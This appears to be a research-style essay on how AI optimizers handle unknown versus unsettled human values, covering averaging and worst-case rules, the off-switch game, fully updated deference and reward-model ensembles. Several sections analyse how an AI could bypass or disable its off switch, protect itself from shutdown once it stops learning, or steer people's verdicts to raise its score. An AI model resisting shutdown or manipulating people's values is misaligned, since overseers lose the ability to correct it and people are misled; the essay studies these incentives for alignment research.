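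If N is as unusual as U, the 0.1-quantilizer also picks N only 1% of the time, however many judgments support it. A designer could fix this by narrowing the top 10% as evidence about N accumulates, but nothing would justify narrowing it for U. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect this kind of safeguard to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts everything the agent plans and does.

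### Can an average do the work of a worst-case rule?

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that any good reason for a worst-case rule can be built into an average instead. He imagines an AI that knows every variable that might matter, but not which ones do. Some are good to have more of. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary, so that losing them makes the first kind worthless. Others, such as suffering, may be disastrous past some point. Each guess about which variables matter gives a different value function, and the AI can maximize either the average of these functions or their minimum.

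Suppose that only one of a trillion trillion candidates is really necessary. An AI that maximizes the average will risk one candidate for a large enough gain, but an AI that maximizes the minimum treats every candidate as necessary. Maximizing the minimum can also lead to worse choices. Suppose a world scores 1,000 on reading one but 0 on reading two, because something that reading two counts as necessary is already gone. A gamble would cut the score on reading one to 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the missing thing back and raising the score on reading two to 1. The gamble raises the expected score on reading two, and therefore the minimum, from 0 to a millionth. The worst-case rule requires the gamble, even though it destroys almost everything that reading one values.

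Armstrong's main point is that an objection to averaging is useful information. If averaging causes a problem, designers can estimate how much they would give up to avoid it and include that in the average. For example, someone might refuse U because a loss matters more than an equal gain. Compared with the familiar option, U gains 9 points on reading one and loses 3 on reading two. If losses count more than three times as much as gains, an optimizer that weights the readings equally rejects U. If losses count ten times as much, it still rejects U but accepts an option worth 40 on reading one and 2 on reading two, because a gain of 35 outweighs a loss of 30. The worst-case rule is like an infinite multiplier on losses, which is hard to defend.

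This argument, which Armstrong describes as "not fully proven", works only if designers may change the scores as well as the weights. Suppose the optimizer also has an option that mirrors U, worth 2 on reading one and 14 on reading two. Whatever the weights, either U or its mirror image now averages at least 8, so no set of weights selects the familiar option, although the worst-case rule does. A coin toss between the two is worth 8 on average on both readings, so an optimizer that may choose at random and compares expected scores should take the toss even under Bewley's rule. More generally, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if plans may include such random choices, the plan with the best worst case is also a best plan under some set of weights. But these weights come from the worst-case calculation, not from evidence.

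### Landmines and other opponents

A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* described a case where the worst-case calculation seems necessary. A driver must choose a route where an enemy has placed mines. If the driver can predict where the mines are likely to be, averaging works well. But suppose there are two roads and one mine, and the enemy can work out the driver's method. Any predictable choice then leads onto the mined road, while a coin toss cuts the risk to one half. To find this strategy, the driver has to consider the worst placement of the mine.

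The unsettled verdict on U involves no adversary, because nobody chose people's possible readings in order to harm them. But a wide search can affect errors much as an adversary would, as the optimizer's curse shows. The objection is therefore a better reason for worst-case thinking about estimation error than about unsettled verdicts.

Abram Demski, who also studies the theory of agents, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argued that an average of several roughly correct value functions is another roughly correct function, so optimizing it strongly may still produce bad results. He added that a reading's weight determines the rate at which the optimizer trades it against other readings, not its share of the results, so a reading with less than half the weight could end up with its lowest possible score.

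One example in the comments is an AI divided between making paperclips and making staples. Suppose it has 100 tons of steel. Reading one gives 1 point for each ton of paperclips, and reading two gives 1.1 points for each ton of staples. If the AI weights the readings equally, it makes only staples. Armstrong answered that this holds only when value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If each reading instead counts the square root of its tonnage, with the same factor of 1.1 for staples, the AI makes about 45 tons of paperclips and 55 tons of staples. So averaging can protect both readings, but only if each has sharply diminishing returns, which the total view of population ethics lacks.

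### Putting the readings on one scale

We can average 14 and 2 only if a point on reading one is worth the same as a point on reading two, and people's settled verdicts may not establish this. If we divide all of reading one's scores by 5, the familiar option is worth 1 and U is worth 2.8 on that reading. Reading one favors U exactly as before, but the averages are now 3 for the familiar option and 2.4 for U, so the optimizer switches from U to the familiar option.

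The worst-case rule has a different weakness, which is that its choice depends on where each reading puts zero. If we add 10 to all of reading two's scores in the original example, the familiar option scores 5 on reading one and 15 on reading two, while U scores 14 and 12. The worst-case rule now favors U, although each reading still compares the options exactly as before. Bewley's rule gives the same answer whatever constant we add to a reading's scores, because it compares options only within a reading.

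Some philosophers have looked for a neutral scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for adjusting moral theories so that their scores have the same variance, which is meant to give each theory an equal say. If the familiar option and U are the only options, this produces an exact tie. Adding an option worth −100 on both readings breaks the tie, even though nobody would choose that option. U then scores 0.17 standard deviations above the familiar option on reading one and only 0.06 below it on reading two, so U wins. An optimizer that uses this method must therefore decide which of the options nobody would choose to count.

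A fixed exchange rate can also stop making sense as the world changes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) considers a rate between total and average well-being that seems reasonable for today's population. If a new technology allowed a much larger population, the total could grow so much that the average hardly affected the outcome.

### What do the weights mean?

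When the only problem is estimation error, the weights are probabilities that evidence can correct. Armstrong imagined a robot crossing a grid, where it loses one point per turn and 10 points for crushing an object people value. The robot has learned that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, so it accepts a nine-turn route that crushes two, with an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. People might keep raising their estimate after seeing the damage, from one in twelve to one in nine and then one in six, when in hindsight they value one in three. The robot can then notice the pattern, adopt one in three itself and take a route that crushes only one object.

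No track record of this kind can correct the weights on U's readings. Demski noted that if we don't assume a true value function, it isn't clear how to ask how well an average performs. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) helps separate several meanings a weight might have. It takes two sources of uncertainty about one's own values from the philosopher Isaac Levi. People may lack the time to reconcile their values, or there may be no unique trade-off between them. If time is the problem, a weight can be a forecast of what people would conclude, so it works like a probability. If there is no unique trade-off, a weight is a decision about how to treat people's values. The paper adds a third source, which is that some ethical theories forbid certain trade-offs. Kantian theories, for example, hold that giving a person a price violates their dignity. Using any weight that lets enough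 money outweigh such a theory already means rejecting it.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that it would be wrong to dictate a precise 50:50 split between efficiency and fairness. Even if ethics experts agreed on everything, they might still find several formulas permissible. As with the two charities, the optimizer may still be able to decide, because U wins if every acceptable weight on reading one is above 25%.

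### An objective that leaves some choices open

Eckersley thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. His reason is a family of theorems in which several convincing principles together produce a circular ranking. The renter who preferred flat D to C, E to D and C to E is a small example, since any complete ranking must violate one of those preferences.

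One alternative is an objective that allows two options to be incomparable. Eckersley proved that such an objective must leave at least two comparisons in such a circle open. If the renter's objective left only the comparison between D and C open, for example, the other two preferences would still imply that C is better than D. A second alternative is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the chances of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. For the renter, that chance is at least a third.

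An agent with an incomplete objective still has to act. Eckersley lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, searching for a clearly better option and researching the question. He considers none of them ideal. In our example, doing nothing keeps the familiar option. Choosing at random gives an average of 9.5 points on reading one and 3.5 on reading two. Treating the options as equally good would let any small improvement decide the choice. A new option worth 6 on both readings would improve on the familiar option without doing worse on either reading.

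Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Even if this is true, it may not apply to an optimizer that averages its readings with fixed weights, because the average is a complete and definite objective.

### Searching harder

An optimizer that searches more options needs more data about N before preferring it to the familiar option. With one noisy option and a margin of one standard error, five judgments are enough. With 1,000 noisy options, the margin has to grow to about four standard errors, so the optimizer needs 65 judgments.

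More judgments don't help with U, and the effect of stronger search depends on the rule. With stronger search, an optimizer that averages the readings will find options with ever larger gains on one reading and ever larger losses on the other, as long as the gains outweigh the losses. Under Bewley's rule, a wider search is more likely to find something better on every reading. In practice, each reading's scores would be estimates, so an option might look better on both readings by luck. The optimizer therefore needs both the shrinking margin within each reading and agreement between the readings.

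Limiting the search isn't always enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which picking the best of more outputs makes the result worse from the start, because the proxy overrates an output that even a little search will find. When values are unknown (N), designers can at least look for the amount of search that gives the highest true reward. When values are unsettled (U), each reading may have its own best amount, and the total view may have none.

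### Steps that nobody can undo

Suppose choosing N is permanent and the optimizer has only one judgment of it. If it could learn N's exact value before choosing, it would gain about 1.2 points on average, because it could avoid N in the 31% of cases where N is worth less than the familiar option. So it should be willing to wait if waiting would lose it fewer points than that. It gains less from waiting as it collects more judgments.

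Waiting gives people time to settle their verdict, but it reveals nothing more about U's value, since both scores are already exact. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggested that an AI should preserve its ability to maximize any candidate value function, partly to allow time to gather evidence. When the verdict is unsettled, the reason to preserve that ability would have to be that people want to keep the choice open. Whether the AI should then leave the decision to them is a separate question.

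Small steps aren't necessarily safer. Suppose an optimizer can move from the familiar option to U in six steps, each adding 1.5 points on reading one and removing 0.5 on reading two. Each step widens the gap between the readings by only 2, so an optimizer that resets its familiar range after every step may accept all six. An optimizer following Bewley's rule wouldn't take the first step, because it loses points on reading two.

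### What to ask people

To learn about N, the optimizer should ask more people the same question, especially if N is among the highest-scoring options. For U, repeating the question only measures the split more precisely. It is more useful to ask which losses people would accept for which gains, or how they would like the disagreement resolved.

People also need a way to answer that they are torn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes dropping the assumption that people can always rank two options, and giving the AI a separate payoff for each competing value. Eckersley noted that some systems already accept answers such as "I don't know" or "equally good". But they treat "I don't know" as no information and "equally good" as a near tie, and neither answer describes a person who understands both options and still can't rank them.

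A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested that the AI should itself choose the most informative questions to ask. This works well for N. But if the AI picks the questions whose answers vary most, it will keep asking about U, because those answers will never stop varying.

A worst-case rule can make information harmful. Suppose an agent can take 4 points for certain, or a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin landed heads. The bet is worth 5 on average, so the agent prefers it. Then someone reveals whether the coin matches a second coin of completely unknown bias. If they match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's worst-case value drops to 0, so the agent takes the 4 points. The same happens if the coins don't match. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information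 can be harmful in this way when the agent can't fall back on a policy that ignores it. An optimizer with a worst-case rule might therefore have a reason not to ask people questions.

### When every option is unfamiliar

If new technology makes every option unfamiliar, an optimizer may have nothing like the option worth 5 to fall back on. How serious this objection is depends on what "unfamiliar" means. Nobody has seen the effects of a newly invented vaccine, but if it safely prevents a disease, it is better on every reading. The doubt is about whether it works, and trials can reduce that doubt, so the vaccine is like N. Even if a machine that copies people's minds worked perfectly, people might still not have settled whether the copies are the same people as the originals, so the machine is more like U.

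The familiar range can therefore include inventions like the vaccine, but an optimizer that judges familiarity by resemblance to past cases would avoid the vaccine too. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner acknowledges that most proposals for limiting an AI's effects rule out certain ways of leaving the familiar situation, which can be a serious drawback.

There is still a case for extra caution about new things whose value everyone would agree on. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin for the precautionary principle. If one option is well understood, the other is open to surprises, and most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of known risks will overrate the second option. Suppose the new option N is 3 points better than the familiar one in every outcome anyone has thought of, and those outcomes get 90%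 of the weight. The familiar option is then better overall only if it is more than 27 points better in the remaining 10%. This caution should fade as people gain experience with the technology.

Sometimes, though, the readings disagree about every option, including doing nothing. Suppose an optimizer has these three.

| Option | Reading one | Reading two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 1 | 5 |
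| Introduce the technology slowly | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Introduce it quickly (U) | 14 | 2 | 8 |

The familiar-range rule now forbids everything. The other rules still work, but they favor different options. The average favors U. Bewley's rule also favors U if doing nothing is the status quo, because U is better than doing nothing on both readings. The worst-case rule favors the slow introduction. A designer who wants to keep the spirit of the familiar-range rule could choose the option whose value differs least between the readings, which is also the slow introduction. But this can't be the only criterion, because it would favor an option worth −50 on both readings.

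## Does an AI still have reason to defer when nothing is left to learn?

So far the optimizer has made the choice itself, but it could instead announce its plan and let a person decide. According to a well-known argument, an AI has a reason to do this as long as it is unsure what the person values. That reason depends on estimation error, so it may disappear once the AI has learned everything it can.

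### The off-switch game

An assistance game is a model of an AI that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal version, in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's reward. The robot doesn't know this reward at first and learns about it from what the human does. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother blocks the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed program would go anyway, but a robot in an assistance game takes her behavior as evidence of what she wants and stays home.

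In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers worked out when such a robot would let someone turn it off. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a probability distribution for it. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

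Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. The gain from waiting follows in three steps:

1. A robot that decides alone acts if the expected value of U is positive and switches itself off otherwise, so it expects max(E[U], 0).
2. If the robot waits, the person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0), which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.
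3. The gain from waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be above or below 0. If U is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[max(U, 0)] equals μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.691 + 2 × 0.352, or about 1.40. A robot that acts alone expects 1, so waiting gains about 0.40.

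| Standard deviation of U | Value if the person decides | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.396 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The last column drops the assumption that the person always chooses correctly, and instead assumes random errors that are equally frequent whatever is at stake. If the standard deviation shrinks as a standard error does, 16 times as many judgments reduce it from 2 to 0.5. The gain then falls by a factor of more than 90, and the robot stops waiting for anyone who errs more than once in about 240 decisions.

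Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off with a milder model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The robot waits if it is unsure and the person is reliable. Their opposite example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

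Designers could try to preserve the robot's reason to wait by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful to its customers. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A robot that knows a person's values exactly may still have reason to defer if the person knows some fact that it doesn't. But the person may also lack facts that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that in this situation even an AI that helps a perfectly rational person sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not defer because it doesn't value learning or isn't certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

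### When the AI has all the evidence

If the robot knows U exactly and the person never errs, waiting and acting alone are worth the same. If asking lowers U at all, or the person might choose wrongly, the robot then does better by acting alone. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The problem can begin before the AI has all the evidence. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that if there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In a debate that Alexander published, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI can foresee when it will have all the evidence, so it will protect itself from shutdown before then.

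How much this matters depends on what the AI ends up believing. If it has learned people's values correctly, it will do what they would have allowed. Alexander imagines an AI whose starting assumptions wrongly imply that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and which is unsure only about the color. It has a reason to ask which color they like, but once they answer "red" it has no reason to listen to anything else they say.

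Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that this could happen only if the AI began by giving zero probability to everything people really want. If it excluded their true values but allowed for values that differed by 0.1%, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values. Alexander concluded that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct. But Russell accepts that an AI that could learn nothing more could maximize the average over its remaining uncertainty.

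This debate assumes there is a true U, which the AI gets either right or wrong. If the verdict is unsettled, the AI can learn everything and still be neither right nor wrong about U.

### Does fuzziness give an AI a reason to ask?

Wei Dai raised a similar worry about Stuart Armstrong's proposal to give an AI a wide range of possible human values. He pointed to an essay in which Jessica Taylor examined several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own values and concluded that none would make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. Once the AI has resolved its uncertainty, it no longer has a reason to defer.

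Armstrong replied in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* that Taylor's criticism doesn't apply to fuzziness, because more information doesn't resolve fuzziness. In the comments on his original essay, he added that he doesn't assume observing people for longer would lead to a single set of values.

He is right that the fuzziness remains, but it doesn't follow that the AI has a reason to defer. Suppose a plan is worth exactly +3 on reading one and −1 on reading two, while being off is worth 0 on both. If one of the readings were correct and the AI thought them equally likely, U would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the first row of the table. A person who knew which reading was correct would allow the plan half the time, so waiting would be worth 1.5, compared with 1 for acting alone.

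If the verdict is unsettled, the person has no definite answer to give. An AI that averages the two readings scores the plan at +1 whatever the person says. If the person would allow the plan half the time, waiting has an expected value of only 0.5, so the AI acts without asking.

More cautious rules don't make the AI ask either. An AI that scores the plan by its worst reading gives it −1 and switches itself off. Under Bewley's rule, it also stays off if being off is the status quo. Fuzziness can therefore make an AI cautious without making it consult anyone. Armstrong told Dai that his proposal was not a design for corrigible agents and was closer to one for low-impact agents.

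### Asking because the choice belongs to people

An AI with nothing left to learn will still defer if its designers leave the choice between readings to people. It then defers because people have the authority to choose. Similarly, a surgeon who can predict that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision is the patient's.

Armstrong's essay partly supports this view. He wrote that once we know everything about a person's possible opinions, how we define the person's actual opinion "is up to us". But if "us" means the designers, they can decide once for everyone, for example by giving the AI a fixed blend of the three views on population. Dai argued that such an AI would not help people settle their own values and would even obstruct them. Once they had settled on something other than the blend, they would want to shut the AI down or change its goal, and either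 would lower its score. So Dai thought that if Armstrong's proposal worked, it would be mostly because a separate solution kept the AI corrigible.

People may also have a settled preference for making such choices themselves. Suppose that on both readings they lose c points whenever the AI decides for them. An averaging AI then gets 1 − c by acting and 0.5 by waiting, so it waits only if c is more than 0.5. But if the plan is worth +300 on one reading and −100 on the other, the AI waits only if c is more than 50. An AI that treats people's authority as one value among others will override it when enough is at stake.

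### Results for people who can't rank their options

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon assume that the AI's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns by Bayesian reasoning from the choices a person makes. The AI then proposes a new option to replace the status quo. It can adopt the option at once, do nothing or defer to the person.

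*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where these results first appeared, begins with a person who can rank every pair of options, as in the original game.

| | AI is unsure of the person's values | AI is certain of the person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring ties with the AI's own best choice |
| Person sometimes errs | Depends on the case | Deferring is never optimal |

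If asking carries a penalty, deferring is never optimal for an AI that is certain of the person's values, even when the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy choices. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

They then considered a person with two utilities, which play the role of readings here. If the person must choose between two incomparable options, they may weigh the utilities differently each time and reverse their choice. The AI would treat these reversals as errors, and the table shows that an AI that is certain never defers to someone who errs. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say they are torn, and the AI to keep a separate score for each utility. They assume the person keeps the status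 quo unless the new option is better.

With these changes, they prove that if the person never errs and the AI is certain, no other choice beats deferring on both utilities. In the example, the person can't rank the plan against being off, so deferring leads to 0 on both utilities. Acting leads to +3 on one and −1 on the other, so neither choice beats the other on both. Under the theorem, the AI may therefore defer but doesn't have to. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided AI takes no action, but this is an extra rule, much like Bewley's inertia assumption.

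They state the same result for an AI that is unsure of the person's values, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose the AI knows that the plan is worth +3 on one reading and −1 on the other, but doesn't know which is which. The person will be torn either way and keep the plan switched off, so deferring is worth 0 on both readings. Acting is better, because it is worth 1 on average on each reading. The proof borrows an argument from the single-utility case, where the person always picks the option with the higher value, but a torn person who keeps the status quo doesn't always do that.

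The paper's approach to shutdown gives an AI a firmer reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues first consider giving the AI a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. The bonus would have to exceed anything the AI could gain by disobeying, and that gain can grow without limit as the AI takes on more tasks. They therefore propose a strict order of priority, in which the AI compares options by usefulness only if they follow the instruction equally well. This priority would hold even if the AI knew people's values completely. They note that the AI may not learn it from data on people's choices. If the records omit whether the person had asked for a shutdown, for example, the AI learns to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the priority in, but leave open how to do so.

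Designers could give the same priority to letting people choose between readings. But a strict priority can paralyze an AI when the priority's terms are vague or the outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that might refuse to drive out for coffee because its top rule is not to kill and every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe way to stop. It is often unclear whether a verdict is unsettled, so an AI that put people's choices first in every possibly unsettled case might have to ask about almost everything.

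### An incentive to influence the verdict

In this model, the person's preferences are fixed before the game starts, so the AI can't change them. But people who choose between readings create a verdict, and the AI may be able to influence it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that an agent that updates its values from what it observes is selecting its future values.

Whether the AI benefits from influencing people depends on how it scores the result. The table continues the example of the plan worth +3 or −1. Without influence, people accept each reading half the time.

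| How the AI scores the plan | Act without asking | Ask | Win people over to reading one, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a settled verdict that it doesn't know | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| By a fixed average of the readings | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By whichever reading people adopt | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| By its shortfall from the best option on the reading people adopt | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When people have a settled verdict, the AI loses by misleading them, because a plan that is really worth −1 is still worth −1 whatever they come to believe. An AI that uses a fixed average gains nothing from asking, but if it has to ask, it gains from persuading people to say yes.

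An AI scored by whichever reading people adopt does have reason to ask them, which resembles the deference designers want. But it also has reason to influence their answer, because persuading them to adopt reading one doubles its expected score from 1.5 to 3. It could even act first and persuade them afterward. The more its score depends on their choice, the more it gains from steering that choice.

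Designers could tell the AI to use the reading that people would have adopted without its influence. But an AI that could predict this reading would not need to ask people. If it couldn't, it would face ordinary uncertainty again, and its reason to ask would fade as its predictions improved.

Scoring by shortfall works better. If people adopt reading one, the best available result is 3, so carrying out the plan has a shortfall of 0. If they adopt reading two, staying off is best and also has a shortfall of 0. The AI therefore prefers asking to acting alone and is indifferent to which reading people choose. But because it scores 0 either way, it also has no reason to avoid influencing them, and it would do so if persuading them were slightly quicker than waiting for them to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar limit in earlier work on shutdown, which at best made a robot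 indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Even an AI that gains nothing from influencing people has to present the question to them in some way, and in Armstrong's simulations the presentation alone could change their answer.

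## Do current reward-uncertainty methods separate the two?

The examples so far gave the optimizer a separate score for each reading. Developers of language models rarely have such scores. They have records of which of two answers people chose, and they use these to train a reward model that gives each answer a single number. Many methods then estimate how uncertain that number is and lower it accordingly. Whether this caution suits unsettled verdicts depends on what the method counts as uncertainty.

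### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of −ln P, so the model learns to assign high probabilities to the choices people made. If many people compare the same two answers and 75% of them pick A, the best-fitting lead is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

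The lead reflects how reliably people pick A, which can differ from how much better they think A is. The lead is huge if everyone finds A very slightly clearer than B, but only 0.4 if 60% of people think A is excellent and 40% think it is harmful. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the formula fixes only the differences between scores.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about a choice

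Researchers usually divide uncertainty into an epistemic part, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and an aleatoric part, which is variation that remains however much data they collect. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, sets out the usual formula. Let q be the probability that the next person picks A, and count a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as 0. Then

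total variance = variance of q + average of q × (1 − q)

The first term is epistemic and measures doubt about q. The second is aleatoric and measures how much individual choices would vary even if the analyst knew q exactly. Suppose the analyst initially treats every value of q as equally likely, and people then split evenly between A and B.

| Choices so far | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
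|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.231 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.248 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.24998 | 0.25 |

The total never changes. Data only move it from the epistemic column to the aleatoric one.

### An even split looks like a tie

Suppose 10,000 people compare A and B, and 5,000 pick each. The epistemic uncertainty is almost zero, and the best-fitting score difference is ln(1) = 0, so the reward model gives both answers the same score. A method that penalizes only epistemic uncertainty subtracts almost nothing from either. The scores and penalties would be the same if A and B differed by one comma and people picked at random. The optimizer therefore treats an unsettled verdict as a tie, without caution.

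A slight majority is also enough to break a tie. If 5,100 of 10,000 people pick A, A's score leads by 0.04, which is twice the standard error, and an optimizer that takes the top score picks A every time. If a million people choose and the share stays at 51%, the lead is 20 standard errors. The extra data greatly reduce the uncertainty about A's lead, although almost half of the people still prefer B.

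A contested answer can also tie with a safe one. In the earlier example, option U was worth 14 on reading one and 2 on reading two, while the familiar option was worth 5 on both. If half of the people hold each reading, half of them choose U over the familiar option, and the reward model scores the two equally. If 60% hold reading one, the model scores U 0.4 higher and the optimizer chooses it, no matter how many more people answer. A choice shows only which option a person preferred, so the data don't show that U gains 9 points on one reading and loses 3 on the other.

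A group of judges can split evenly because they are careless, because they hold firm but opposite views, or because each of them is torn. The reward model receives the same numbers in each case, so an even split doesn't prove that the verdict is unsettled.

### Rules for combining several reward models

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble and measure how much its members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the members' scores into one:

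- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the designer chooses λ

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rules with ten models, eight of which give a response a high score while two flag it. Suppose the eight score it 3 and the two score it −1. The mean is 2.2, the worst case is −1, and the variance is 2.56, so the third rule gives 0.92 with λ = ½.

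Hahami and colleagues showed that a single formula connects all three rules:

score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula comes from imagining an opponent who shifts probability toward the low scores but is penalized for moving far from the original distribution, with β setting the size of the penalty. When β is very large, the penalty prevents any change and the result is the mean. As β approaches 0, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). The table shows the results of both versions for the ten models.

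| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score below −1, lower than any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that nothing in the ensemble could justify such a value. The variance is also hard to measure. With five models, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

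In standard training, β also controls how far the language model may move from its original behavior. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both purposes for simplicity, but say that the two need not coincide. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, with the signs reversed, for an agent that isn't worried about being exploited. At β = 1, it gives the same response a score of 2.78, which is above the mean. The caution therefore comes from the imagined opponent, and uncertainty alone doesn't require it.

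### Eight against two

Suppose the response contains an invented reference that only two of the ten models have detected. People have a settled verdict on invented references, so the eight high scores are errors. If people judge more responses of this kind, the eight scores should fall toward −1. If the two low scores were the errors, they would rise toward 3 instead. Either way, the variance shrinks and all the rules end up giving the same, correct number. Until then, a cautious rule protects the optimizer. If a plain alternative is worth 1, an optimizer using the mean would choose the response with the invented reference, while one using the formula would reject it whenever β is below about 1.4.

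Now suppose the response is a blunt critique of a grieving person's poem. Eight models score it 3 for its honesty, two score it −1 for its unkindness, and neither group is mistaken. The mean of 2.2 therefore doesn't estimate a correct value, and the eight-to-two split only reflects how many models of each kind training happened to produce. If training had produced five of each, the mean would be 1, tying with the plain alternative. The worst case would still be −1, because it doesn't depend on the split.

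This disagreement between models won't last either, because the members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same pool of choices and converge on the same score given enough data. If 80% of people prefer the critique to an alternative that scores 0, every member should end up near ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The variance then disappears and every rule returns 1.4, although a fifth of the people still object as strongly as before.

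When data are scarce, ensemble rules conflate the two reasons for caution, because either one can make the models disagree. When data are plentiful, the rules ignore unsettled verdicts. Hahami and colleagues intend the variance to measure estimation error alone, and say it helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. They also recommend recording each judge's confidence, since ordinary training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. That would help identify people who are nearly torn, but a judge who reports 50% may be torn, indifferent or unsure.

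### What the ensemble experiments tested

Coste and colleagues followed the method of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single model. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimization. With reinforcement learning, these two rules removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

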